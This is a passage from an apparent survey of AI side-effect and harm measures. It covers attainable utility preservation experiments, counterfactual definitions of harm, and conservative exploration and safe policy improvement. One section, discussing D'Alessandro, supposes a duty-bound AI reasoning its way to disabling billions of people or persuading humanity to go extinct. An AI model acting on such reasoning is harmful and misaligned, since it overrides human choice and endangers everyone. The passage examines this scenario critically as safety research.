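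AUP got the best possible result in all five tests. An ordinary learner with no penalty failed with the crate, the pacing person and the switch. A version of AUP that counted only losses failed only with the switch, as expected from the argument about shutdown. A version with no model of the environment also failed only with the switch, because it could compare only one step ahead. Relative reachability failed with the switch and the vase, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their baseline and counted every change, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether tracking goals is better than tracking states.

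In the crate environment, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If the values of different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have had to draw an enormous number before finding one that happened to protect it.

These worlds had a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, and concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Within months, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around creating and destroying cells, and earns reward for building gray patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. Green patterns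 earn nothing, and the agent can disturb moving patterns just by coming close. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent.

The environment has billions of states, so learning to pursue a goal that assigns a random number to each one would take far too long. Instead, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number, which nobody had chosen for its meaning, was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximize it, then another 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty in place, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

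| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers also tried a cruder rule that penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the two tasks where AUP did least well, this rule caused even fewer side effects, but the agent earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP allows more movement because it penalizes reversible changes only lightly. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most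 (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, this limit is about 2 out of a possible 33 for a change that takes two steps to undo.

The main results come from the same levels the agents had trained on, with only eight levels in each set. When every episode used a new level, side effects increased, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO. It is unclear why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, since more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The agent also learned faster with the penalty than without it, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted partly as reward shaping. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

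Turner later included this work in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). More recent proposals still protect options, but often change whose options they protect. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) is a research agenda about groups of AI agents that come to depend on one another. It aims to preserve a supervisor's ability to intervene, and proposes studying when an update to the group leaves at least one workable intervention. Shutting everything down would satisfy any limit on risk but not a requirement to provide a service.

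*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options through an added reward. The paper's own method protects the people the agent affects, through a constraint the agent must satisfy before it pursues its objective. An earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues puts the task first. Their agent learns from feedback which side effects are bad, then reduces them as far as it can without exceeding a fixed allowance for lost task performance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty during use.

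Researchers working on language-model agents have mostly addressed side effects through evaluations, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). ToolEmu, for example, has a language model imitate real tools so that risky actions show up without doing harm. Another system, POLAR, blocks tool calls that are difficult to reverse, which is close to turning the unreachability penalty into a hard constraint.

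### The bucket, the pigeon and the pedestrian

The success of random goals raised the hope that designers could leave human values out of an impact measure. Stuart Armstrong thinks this is impossible. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) gives the example Krakovna mentioned on AXRP, of a robot that can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The robot's movements are the same whatever the water is for, but how easily the water can be restored depends on why people value it. If they just want a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If a factory needs the exact balance of salts that was in it, restoring the water takes a lot of work. If the bucket held the last bathwater of someone's dead husband, nothing can restore it.

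Armstrong argues that the caution that might lead the robot to leave the bucket alone would also rule out every other action. Almost everything we do is strictly irreversible, since even walking across a room permanently rearranges the air. Any action, however trivial, also ruins some possible goal. Armstrong invents a goal that assigns an astronomically bad value to a yellow light being on in a certain room during a certain hour. By that standard, switching on the light has more impact than starting a nuclear war. An AI that had to preserve every possible goal could do nothing, so someone has to decide that the vase matters and the air currents around it don't. Armstrong accepts that this decision requires much less than a full account of human values, because people who disagree about morals and politics still agree about vases and air currents.

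The online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* includes a version of this objection aimed at AUP. In the physical world, most random goals would be about the arrangement of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive molecules would have no such goals, but it might not perceive a poisonous gas either.

Turner replied that the bucket example rests on a misunderstanding of AUP's aim, which is to stop an AI from taking so much control that people can no longer get it to do what they want. AUP doesn't try to work out what people would mind. A robot that spills the wrong bucket has upset someone, but its owner can still correct it or switch it off. If catastrophes require an AI to gain a great deal of power, a designer can guard against them without knowing which spills people would mind.

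Another commenter defended AUP using the bucket example. If a salt mixture is expensive to recreate, spilling it sets back every goal that needs the mixture by about the cost of replacing it, while spilling ordinary water sets back hardly anything. The penalty would then follow the economic value of the contents without any information about human preferences. This seems right for the factory, but not for the widow, whose loss doesn't depend on the price of water.

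Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020, in a comment on Krakovna's post about the car and the red light. He wrote that a pedestrian going from alive to dead is a disaster, while a pigeon going from standing on the road to flying is fine, and that an impact measure must take some account of meaning to tell them apart. Krakovna disagreed about this example, arguing that hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than making the pigeon fly, so a measure based on options already penalizes it more.

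Her answer works because a pigeon in flight can land again. It's less convincing if the car kills the pigeon. In a model that records only whether the person and the pigeon are alive, either death puts half of the states out of reach, so relative reachability penalises both equally. A more detailed model might distinguish the two deaths, since people can do many things that pigeons can't, but somebody has to decide what goes into it. Koen Holtman made a similar point in the same discussion when he asked about an AI that must choose between driving over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that tuning constants in a formula for lost options could reproduce people's views about that choice.

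Krakovna then agreed that impact measures would probably need some information of this kind, though she wanted to keep it to a minimum. She thought an AI might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world, and a designer could then use it to weight the states or goals in the formula. Turner conceded that a complete solution for side effects would need such information, since a preference for cats over pigeons is a matter of values. But he thought AUP could do much to prevent ordinary side effects without it, and he still expected that a clean solution to power-seeking would not need it.

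The experiments don't settle the dispute in AUP's favour. Randomly chosen goals protected the crate, but the programmers had already decided what was worth describing in its world. They had included a crate, some walls and a target location, and left out the air.

Turner named another limit that better weights would not remove. If an agent broke a vase on the other side of the planet without affecting its own ability to achieve things later, AUP would give no penalty, however much the vase mattered to its owner.

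## Counterfactual definitions of harm

Definitions of harm start from the person affected, rather than from a physical quantity such as a water level or from the agent's own options. Philosophers most often discuss the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In a directional constraint based on this account, X is one person's welfare, and the inaction baseline is the welfare she would have had if the AI had not performed the act in question.

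### Better off without it

The comparative account works well in cases like a careless driver breaking somebody's leg, but it works less well in others. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve, another thief, would have taken them. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him, though nearly everyone thinks she did. Philosophers call cases like this pre-emption.

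Now suppose that the clubs belong to Alice, who thinks about giving them to Bob but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the gift, but Alice seems only to have failed to benefit him, not to have harmed him. Whether such a failure counts as harm depends partly on expectations. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects one. Only the American waiter has a strong claim to have been harmed. The philosopher Ben Bradley thought pre-emption and failure to benefit were such serious problems that he recommended replacing the notion of harm with less troublesome ones.

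The account also struggles when several agents jointly ensure a bad result. Suppose two factories each spill enough solvent into the aquifer to make the water undrinkable. Each owner can correctly point out that the other spill would have ruined the water anyway, so by the comparative account neither of them harmed the town. (Spills too small to notice raise a different problem, since here either spill was enough.)

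### Harm in a causal model

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula. They use a structural causal model, which consists of variables, an equation for each variable, and probabilities for unobserved background factors, such as a patient's allergies. Given the background factors, the equations determine everything that happens. To work out what would have happened under a different action, they infer the likely background factors from the actual outcome, change the action, and run the equations again with the same factors. Krakovna wanted the same kind of comparison for the visitor who might eat the sushi.

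Let a be the action, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U the utility of the person affected, a number for how well things go for her. Let ā be a default action that the designer chooses, and y* an outcome it might have led to. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over every possible y*. As in the penalties on losses only, the maximum leaves out every case in which the person did at least as well as she would have done under the default. To predict the harm of an action in advance, one averages h over the outcomes that the action might have.

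Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died.

| Patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
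|---|---|---|
| 50 who would survive untreated | 50 survive | 40 survive, 10 die |
| 50 who would die untreated | 30 survive, 20 die | 40 survive, 10 die |
| All 100 | 80 survive | 80 survive |

With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. Average survival can hide this difference because treatment 2 kills ten people but saves ten more than treatment 1 does among those who would have died untreated. Expected benefit, defined the same way for gains, is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between them.

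A harm-averse agent instead maximizes U − λh, so it accepts an extra unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied this to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on data from randomized trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with a 2 percent smaller average effect reduced expected harm by 90 percent.

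Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, an investor's stake has an expected return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies the stake by 20 if λ is lower. Like the β of an impact penalty, λ is a weight that the designer can set too low.

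### Objectives that ignore what would have happened

An objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome can produce the same behavior in one population but fail in another. For example, it could count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. But in another population, treatment 1 might be the one that causes fatal allergies, while treatment 2 either cures people or does nothing. If both treatments still save 80 percent of patients, the objective still favors treatment 1, and the mistake doesn't show in the survival figures.

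Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define an action as needlessly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They assume that there are at least two alternatives to the default, and that the person cares enough about outcomes that no action is preferable regardless of its result. Under these assumptions, for every objective that ignores counterfactuals, the link between actions and outcomes could change so that a needlessly harmful policy maximizes the objective, even if the agent retrains after the change. Maximizing U − λh never leads to needless harm when λ is above zero.

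They prove a similar theorem about agents that maximize the person's own expected utility, but it shows only that such an agent may choose the more harmful of two actions with equal expected utility. The agent already picks an action with the highest expected utility, so any alternative that is at least as good must be tied with it. The aripiprazole result seems more relevant in practice, because there a utility maximizer accepts about ten times the harm for a slightly larger average effect.

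### Causes, and a default level of welfare

The formula still gives the wrong answer about Alice's theft, because Bob loses his clubs in both worlds. Richens and colleagues handle this by counting only some of the ways an action affects a person. They hold Eve's behavior fixed, so she still steals nothing, and ask how Bob would have fared if Alice hadn't robbed him. He would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

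Someone has to decide when to hold another person's behavior fixed in the counterfactual. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In a second story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The two stories have the same causal model with different labels. Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behavior fixed in the robbery, which makes Alice's theft harmful, but let it vary in the shooting, which makes Alice's shot harmless compared with not firing. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler too much freedom to get whatever answer seems right.

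Their own definition relies on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation. An act caused an outcome if both occurred and, with some other facts held as they actually were, a different act would have led to a different outcome. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. The modeler chooses a default utility, the level of welfare the person could reasonably expect. An act harms her if her welfare ends up below that level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Alice's theft harms Bob because, with Eve's inaction held fixed, he would have kept his golf clubs if Alice had not robbed him. Keeping one's own clubs is harmless if the would-be recipient had no reason to expect them. But if he is a golfer's caddy who has received new clubs every season, his default utility is higher, and the golfer harms him by keeping them.

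Beckers and colleagues add a stricter notion of harm for cases where the alternative would have been worse. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, much less severely than a collision would have. The car harmed Bob, because he would have been unhurt if it had hit neither the fence nor the other car. But it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have led to the collision. Bob disputes the second verdict, because he thinks he could have avoided both the fence and the car if the system had alerted him. If alerting him was an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which actions were available, though it doesn't settle who is right.

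Under this theory the two factories harmed the town together. Removing either spill alone makes no difference, but removing both leaves the water clean, so the pair of spills is the cause and each spill is part of it. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives each factory a harm of zero. Holding other behavior fixed doesn't change this result, because neither spill affected the other. A council could treat the two factories as a single agent and find that this agent did harm. Under either definition, the council would still have to decide how much to blame each owner.

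### The officer and the soldier

Richens and colleagues offer a case in which the two definitions disagree. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

| | First sniper | Second sniper | Soldier |
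|---|---|---|---|
| Officer stays (what happened) | holds fire | shoots | dies |
| Officer swims out | shoots | holds fire | dies |
| Officer swims out, first sniper's behavior held fixed | holds fire | holds fire | lives |

If the default action is a rescue attempt, Richens and colleagues compare the first two rows. The soldier dies in both, so by their definition the officer did no harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition also allows a comparison with the third row, where the soldier lives. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, because otherwise the second sniper would not have harmed the soldier either. By this definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier by staying on the bank, and even strictly harmed him, since a rescue attempt would really have ended no worse.

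Richens and colleagues call this a false positive, because the third row could never have happened. That seems right, but they find Alice guilty by relying on a world in which neither she nor Eve robs Bob, and that world could not have happened either. Their approach gets both cases right only because a person decides in each case whose behavior to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues' definition needs no such decision, but under it the officer causes harm as well as the thief. Either approach would cause problems for an AI that had to judge harm without human help.

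Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives zero harm, because that is what the doctor did. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that anyone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment. That answers the counterexample, but an AI would have to know which question people were asking in order to choose the right default.

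Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to amounts of harm in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022). According to Richens and colleagues, the basic version compares each result with the best that any available action could have achieved in that case. This standard does not distinguish between the two treatments, because 20 in 100 patients die under each, and 16 of those 20 would have lived with the other treatment.

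### What averages leave open

Richens and colleagues get the figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 by assuming that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover untreated. No trial can show whether this is true, because a trial never observes the same patient both with and without the drug. It can show only that 80 percent of treated patients and 50 percent of untreated patients survive. Those results would also fit a harm of 0, if all 20 of the patients in 100 who die after treatment 2 would have died anyway, or a harm of 0.2, if all of them would have recovered untreated.

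In general, if a share p of people survive under the default and a share q survive under the action, the harm is between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q). Treatment 1 has the same survival rates, so the same trial would also give a range of 0 to 0.2 for its harm. To conclude that the harm is zero, we have to know how the drug works, namely that it either cures people or does nothing.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face the same gap when they train agents with a harm penalty. They subtract β times the harm rate from the reward, where the harm rate is the share of people who would have done better under a reference action. Calculating this rate requires assuming a correlation ρ between each person's outcomes under the two actions. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1, and outcomes under either action follow a bell curve with a standard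 deviation of 1. Their formula then implies that the treatment harms about 24 percent of people if ρ is 0, 1 percent if ρ is 0.9, and 30 percent if ρ is −0.9. Because all three figures fit the same data, Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ, which makes the uncertainty visible but may leave the designer with a very wide range of harm rates. The harm rate also covers only the immediate outcomes of each step, so later damage lowers the agent's expected reward but isn't counted as harm from the action that caused it.

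Some harms are easier to estimate than others. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge who can release an arrested person, supervise him or detain him. To tell whether releasing him harmed the public, one must know both that he committed a crime after release and that he would not have done so under supervision. Data on averages are not enough to determine how often both are true. Whether detention harmed him unnecessarily depends only on whether he would have stayed out of trouble under a more lenient decision, since detention is certain to burden him. With suitable data, one can determine how often that is true.

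An outside observer also cannot read off an AI's own estimate of the harm it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even if the AI correctly predicts the average effects of its actions, its behavior only narrows down how much harm it believes it is causing. (The limits printed in their theorem don't fit their own definition. For treatment 2 they would give a harm of 0.3 to 0.5, although only 20 percent of patients die. The definition implies 0 to 0.2.)

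Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimizing the chance of harm can lead in a circle. They imagine three options for tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects). With no treatment, a sixth of patients get outcome 1 and the rest get outcome 4. With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5. With weak antibiotics, five-sixths get outcome 3 and the rest get outcome 6. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms could keep cycling through the three options forever, like the AI that had to raise two of three measures.

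Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility compared with standard care. Trials can measure this, and the definition cannot lead the hospital in a circle, but it treats the drug that kills ten healthy-enough patients as no worse than the one that kills nobody. The hospital gets into trouble because it counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. If it instead requires the expected benefit of each switch to be at least 1 + λ times the expected harm, with λ zero or more, average utility cannot fall. This harm-averse rule therefore avoids the bad circles, but the hospital still needs the individual counterfactuals to apply it.

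### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no specification of harm can be complete. His theorem compares the entropy H(O), which measures uncertainty about which cases are truly harmful, with the mutual information I(O;I), which measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that I(O;I) is always smaller than H(O) if the truth about harm is external to the specification.

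Young's proof is a two-step sketch. The truth is external, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would lack nothing, so no specification is complete. But the first step assumes the conclusion. A coin toss is external to the notebook where someone writes down the result, yet the notebook can fully record whether the coin landed heads. To rule out a complete specification of harm, Young would need to show that harm differs from the coin toss in some relevant way. He presents his further claims as conjectures, including the claim that no finite amount of learning can capture the full meaning of "harm", and he concedes that others could challenge his assumptions.

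It is easier to believe the weaker claim that no specification can match an answer people have not settled on. For example, people disagree about whether a hospital should first treat five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests how to live with this. Business partners routinely sign incomplete contracts, then renegotiate when they know more or let a third party, such as a court, fill the gaps. Richens and colleagues' formula also leaves people to supply the utility function and the default action. Young recommends building systems that can operate safely with incomplete specifications, so his argument is no reason to reject a partial definition. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows why a designer should worry about an AI that optimizes hard using one.

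### Could a duty not to harm be dangerous?

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) worries about an AI that has learned its duties too well. Deontology is a family of moral theories based on duties, permissions and prohibitions. In moderate versions, the reasons against harming people are much stronger than those for benefiting them. Harm aversion has a similar structure, since a unit of harm outweighs 100 units of benefit when λ is 100.

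D'Alessandro adapts an argument against having children. Creating a person causes her to feel both pain and pleasure, and so both harms and benefits her. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms. The expected benefits of a typical life to the person who lives it don't meet that standard, so having children is wrong. He also discusses a broader argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Almost everything people do slightly changes when others conceive, and so which people will exist. Anyone who acts therefore helps to cause all the harms in those people's lives. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, people should do as little as possible.

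An AI that accepted such reasoning might stop working. But it might expect people to use it, or its successors, to fill the galaxy with new beings. If it wanted to minimize its own future violations, it could decide that disabling ten billion people now was better than helping to create 10²³ people later. Or it could persuade humanity, without force, to stop having children.

The comparative account blocks the second step of the argument against having children. On this account, harm depends on whether a person is better off on balance, so the pains in a good life don't make her birth a harm. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's reply to the argument about doing as little as possible. Unruh argues that if an act increases nobody's risk of suffering harm, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

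Whether an AI may carry out the plan to disable humanity also depends on how the designer states the duty. Under a hard constraint on each action, the AI may not disable anyone, even to prevent greater harm. A penalty that adds up harm over time offers less protection, because the AI may do some harm now to avoid doing more later. D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers think people have a duty to commit a wrong now if it keeps them from committing more later. Neither version clearly rules out persuading humanity to go extinct, because people who never exist are not worse off, and a rule against harming individuals might therefore allow it.

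D'Alessandro considers adding strict safety rules that override everything else. If the rules forbid any chance of serious harm, they forbid nearly every action. If they allow harm below some probability, the threshold is arbitrary, and the AI has no reason to prefer one forbidden act to another, even when it must choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction. He also considers counting harm only twice as much as benefit, but objects that the theory would then start to resemble consequentialism, which judges acts by the total good they do. That resemblance may matter to a deontologist, but a designer who wants a safe system has little reason to care how the theory is classified.

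## Never doing worse than a trusted policy

To judge harm, an AI has to estimate what would have happened to each person it affects. Designers often have an easier baseline, a policy that people already use and trust. In the aquifer example, the council could require the AI to do at least as well as the engineer who ran the pumps before it. The baseline is then the engineer's policy, the measure X is performance, and "worse" means earning less reward than the engineer would have.

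An AI that copies the engineer satisfies this rule, but the council gains nothing by installing it. To improve on the engineer, the AI has to do things whose results it doesn't yet know, and some of them will turn out badly. Most research on conservative policies is about how much the AI may lose while it learns.

### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied the simplest version. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Their example is a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to test new content for its website but can never afford to be more than 10 percent below its current revenue. The constraint, which must hold at every time t, is

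total reward up to t ≥ (1 − a) × what the trusted option would have earned up to t

Suppose the trusted option earns 10 a day and a is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 9 a day. Each day the learner copies the trusted option adds 1 to its slack, the amount by which its total exceeds the required minimum. A day that earns nothing uses up 9. After 50 days of copying, the learner has earned 500 and has 50 units of slack, enough for five days of earning nothing. After those five days, the total is still 500 and the minimum is 495. A sixth would break the rule by raising the minimum to 504.

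Experiments use less slack as the learner finds out more. If it is confident that a new option earns at least 7, a day of testing uses 2 units instead of 9. An option that earns 12 adds 3 units a day, so the learner no longer needs the trusted option.

A cautious company might copy its old website until it had enough slack to cover everything a learning algorithm could lose, and only then start experimenting. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the loss from learning by a factor that grows as a shrinks. Each day, their own algorithm picks the option that an ordinary learning algorithm would try and works out the lowest plausible total if it tries that option. If this total still satisfies the constraint, it goes ahead, and otherwise it uses the trusted option for the day. The constraint then adds a separate amount to the ordinary loss from learning. This amount is roughly proportional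 to 1/a, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their simulations with a at 0.1, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no constraint.

When a is very small, there is almost no room to learn. If a is 0.001 and the company plans for 1,000 days, copying can build up only 10 units of slack, which is one day's earnings.

### When experiments change the world

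In a bandit problem, a choice doesn't affect the rewards the options will give later, so the learner can always rebuild its slack by returning to the trusted option. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner may not be able to do this when its actions change the state of the world.

Suppose the aquifer AI used its five days of earning nothing for an experiment that drained the wells, and has 5 units of slack left. It goes back to the engineer's policy, but with the wells low, that policy earns only 8 a day. The constraint still compares the AI with an engineer who never drained the wells, so the minimum keeps rising by 9 a day. The AI loses one unit of slack each day it copies the engineer, and it breaks the rule on the sixth day. Returning to the trusted policy doesn't undo the effects of earlier actions.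 The baseline works like the inaction baseline, with the engineer's policy in place of doing nothing.

An AI therefore has to check before each experiment whether it could still satisfy the constraint afterwards. Garcelon and colleagues give an algorithm that does this with high probability, but they assume that the system eventually returns to every state whatever policy the AI follows. This assumption rules out permanent damage, so the guarantee no longer applies if seawater ruins the aquifer.

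The AI must also estimate its slack, because it observes what it earned but not what its policies would earn on average. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, extend the cumulative constraint to problems with continuous states and actions. Their algorithm uses records of all its past runs to estimate how good each earlier policy was, taking the low end of the plausible range. It experiments only if the sum of these low estimates satisfies the constraint.

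### Why "never worse at any moment" is too much to ask

A council might prefer a stricter rule, that the AI never fall behind the engineer. An AI cannot guarantee this while it is learning, partly because of luck. Suppose the engineer's policy earns either 0 or 20 each day with equal probability, and the AI copies it exactly but its results are independent of the engineer's. There is a one-in-four chance that on the first day the AI earns 0 and the engineer would have earned 20. After 100 days, their totals will differ by 100 or more about half the time. Garcelon and colleagues observe that even the best possible policy would sometimes fail such a test, and that an allowance for luck would have to keep growing.

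They therefore compare expected rewards, which average over luck. The constraint can use the rewards actually received if the trusted option always gives the same reward. Wu and colleagues show that a learner can then satisfy the constraint with certainty by experimenting only when its slack covers the worst possible result. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also applies the constraint to received rewards.

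The other obstacle is that the AI doesn't know how well a new pump setting will perform, and averaging doesn't change that. If a is 0, copying the engineer adds no slack, so the AI may try a new setting only if it is already certain that the setting earns at least 10, and it can't gain that certainty by trying the setting.

A compromise is to allow a small loss but not let the AI save up the allowance for later. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule separately to each episode, a complete run of a task such as a robot's walk from start to finish. The expected reward in each episode may fall at most κ below that of the trusted policy. If each day is an episode and κ is 1, the AI's expected reward on day 51 must still be at least 9, however well it did on the first 50 days, so it can't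 use those earlier gains to make up for five days of earning nothing.

The AI can still learn by mixing policies. If a new setting might earn nothing, the AI can use it with probability 0.1 and follow the engineer otherwise, which gives an expected reward of at least 9. Once the AI learns that the setting earns at least 5, it can raise the probability to 0.2. The algorithm by Li and colleagues mixes the two policies in this way at each step, and the reward it loses while learning grows no faster than it would without the constraint. But the additional loss is at most proportional to 1/κ², so this bound becomes a hundred times larger if the designer cuts the tolerance κ to a tenth of its value, and infinite at κ = 0.

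Li and colleagues argue that their rule suits robots better than a cumulative one, since doing well on earlier walks doesn't make it acceptable for a robot to damage itself on today's. That seems right, but the rule applies only to the expected reward of each walk. If a robot has a one in ten chance of falling on each walk, and earns 10 when it stays upright and nothing when it falls, its expected reward is 9 every time and it always passes.

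### Changing only what the data support

If the AI may not experiment, it can still learn from records of what the engineer did. In safe policy improvement, the designer gives the AI a fixed set of data collected under the trusted policy, and the AI must produce a new policy that is very likely to do at least about as well.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a method that departs from the trusted policy only where there are enough data. The AI counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the AI copies the trusted policy's probability of taking it in that state. For the other actions, it builds a model from the data and chooses the one the model predicts will earn the most.

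Suppose that at one water level the engineer chose the low pump setting on 600 days, medium on 300 and high on 100. With N at 200, the AI must keep using the high setting 10 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it can use whichever of the other two settings did better. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant in which the AI may use a rare action less often than the engineer did, but not more often. This variant was even safer in their experiments, though their safety proof does not cover it.

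The proof for the main method gives the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is no more than ζ below that of the trusted policy, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2·S·A·2^S / δ)) − G

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible magnitude of the total reward, γ is the discount factor, and G is the gain the model predicts. If G is large enough, ζ is negative and the new policy is very likely to be a real improvement. The guarantee requires finite numbers of states and actions and a known trusted policy. The environment must also behave as it did when the engineer's data were collected, so a change in the climate would invalidate the guarantee.

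The horizon, roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is 1/(1 − γ). For a fixed V, the error term grows in proportion to the horizon, so looking twice as far ahead takes four times as much data for the same guarantee. If V also doubles, because the agent has twice as much time to collect reward, the guarantee needs sixteen times as much data.

*More for Less* (2023) rearranges the formula to give the number of observations the AI needs. Consider a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 20 steps and a maximum total reward of 1. To keep the loss to at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, ignoring the predicted gain, the AI needs about 17 million observations of an action in a state before it may change how often it takes that action there. That is more than any town's records would contain. In practice, designers treat the required number of observations, N, as a setting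 to tune, and the evidence for safety comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 randomly generated datasets in each environment, and their methods did better than existing ones both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs.

A fixed threshold is also crude, since it forbids any change after 199 observations and allows any change after 200. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead gives each state a budget for changes to the policy. Changing the probability of an action uses up the budget faster if the action is rare in the data. Suppose the budget is 0.07, and each percentage point of change uses 0.005 for the high setting and 0.002 for the low one. The AI may then shift at most 10 percentage points from low to high. In experiments, this method did better on both average reward and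 safety. Its general guarantee is weaker, though, because the possible loss grows with the cube of the horizon.

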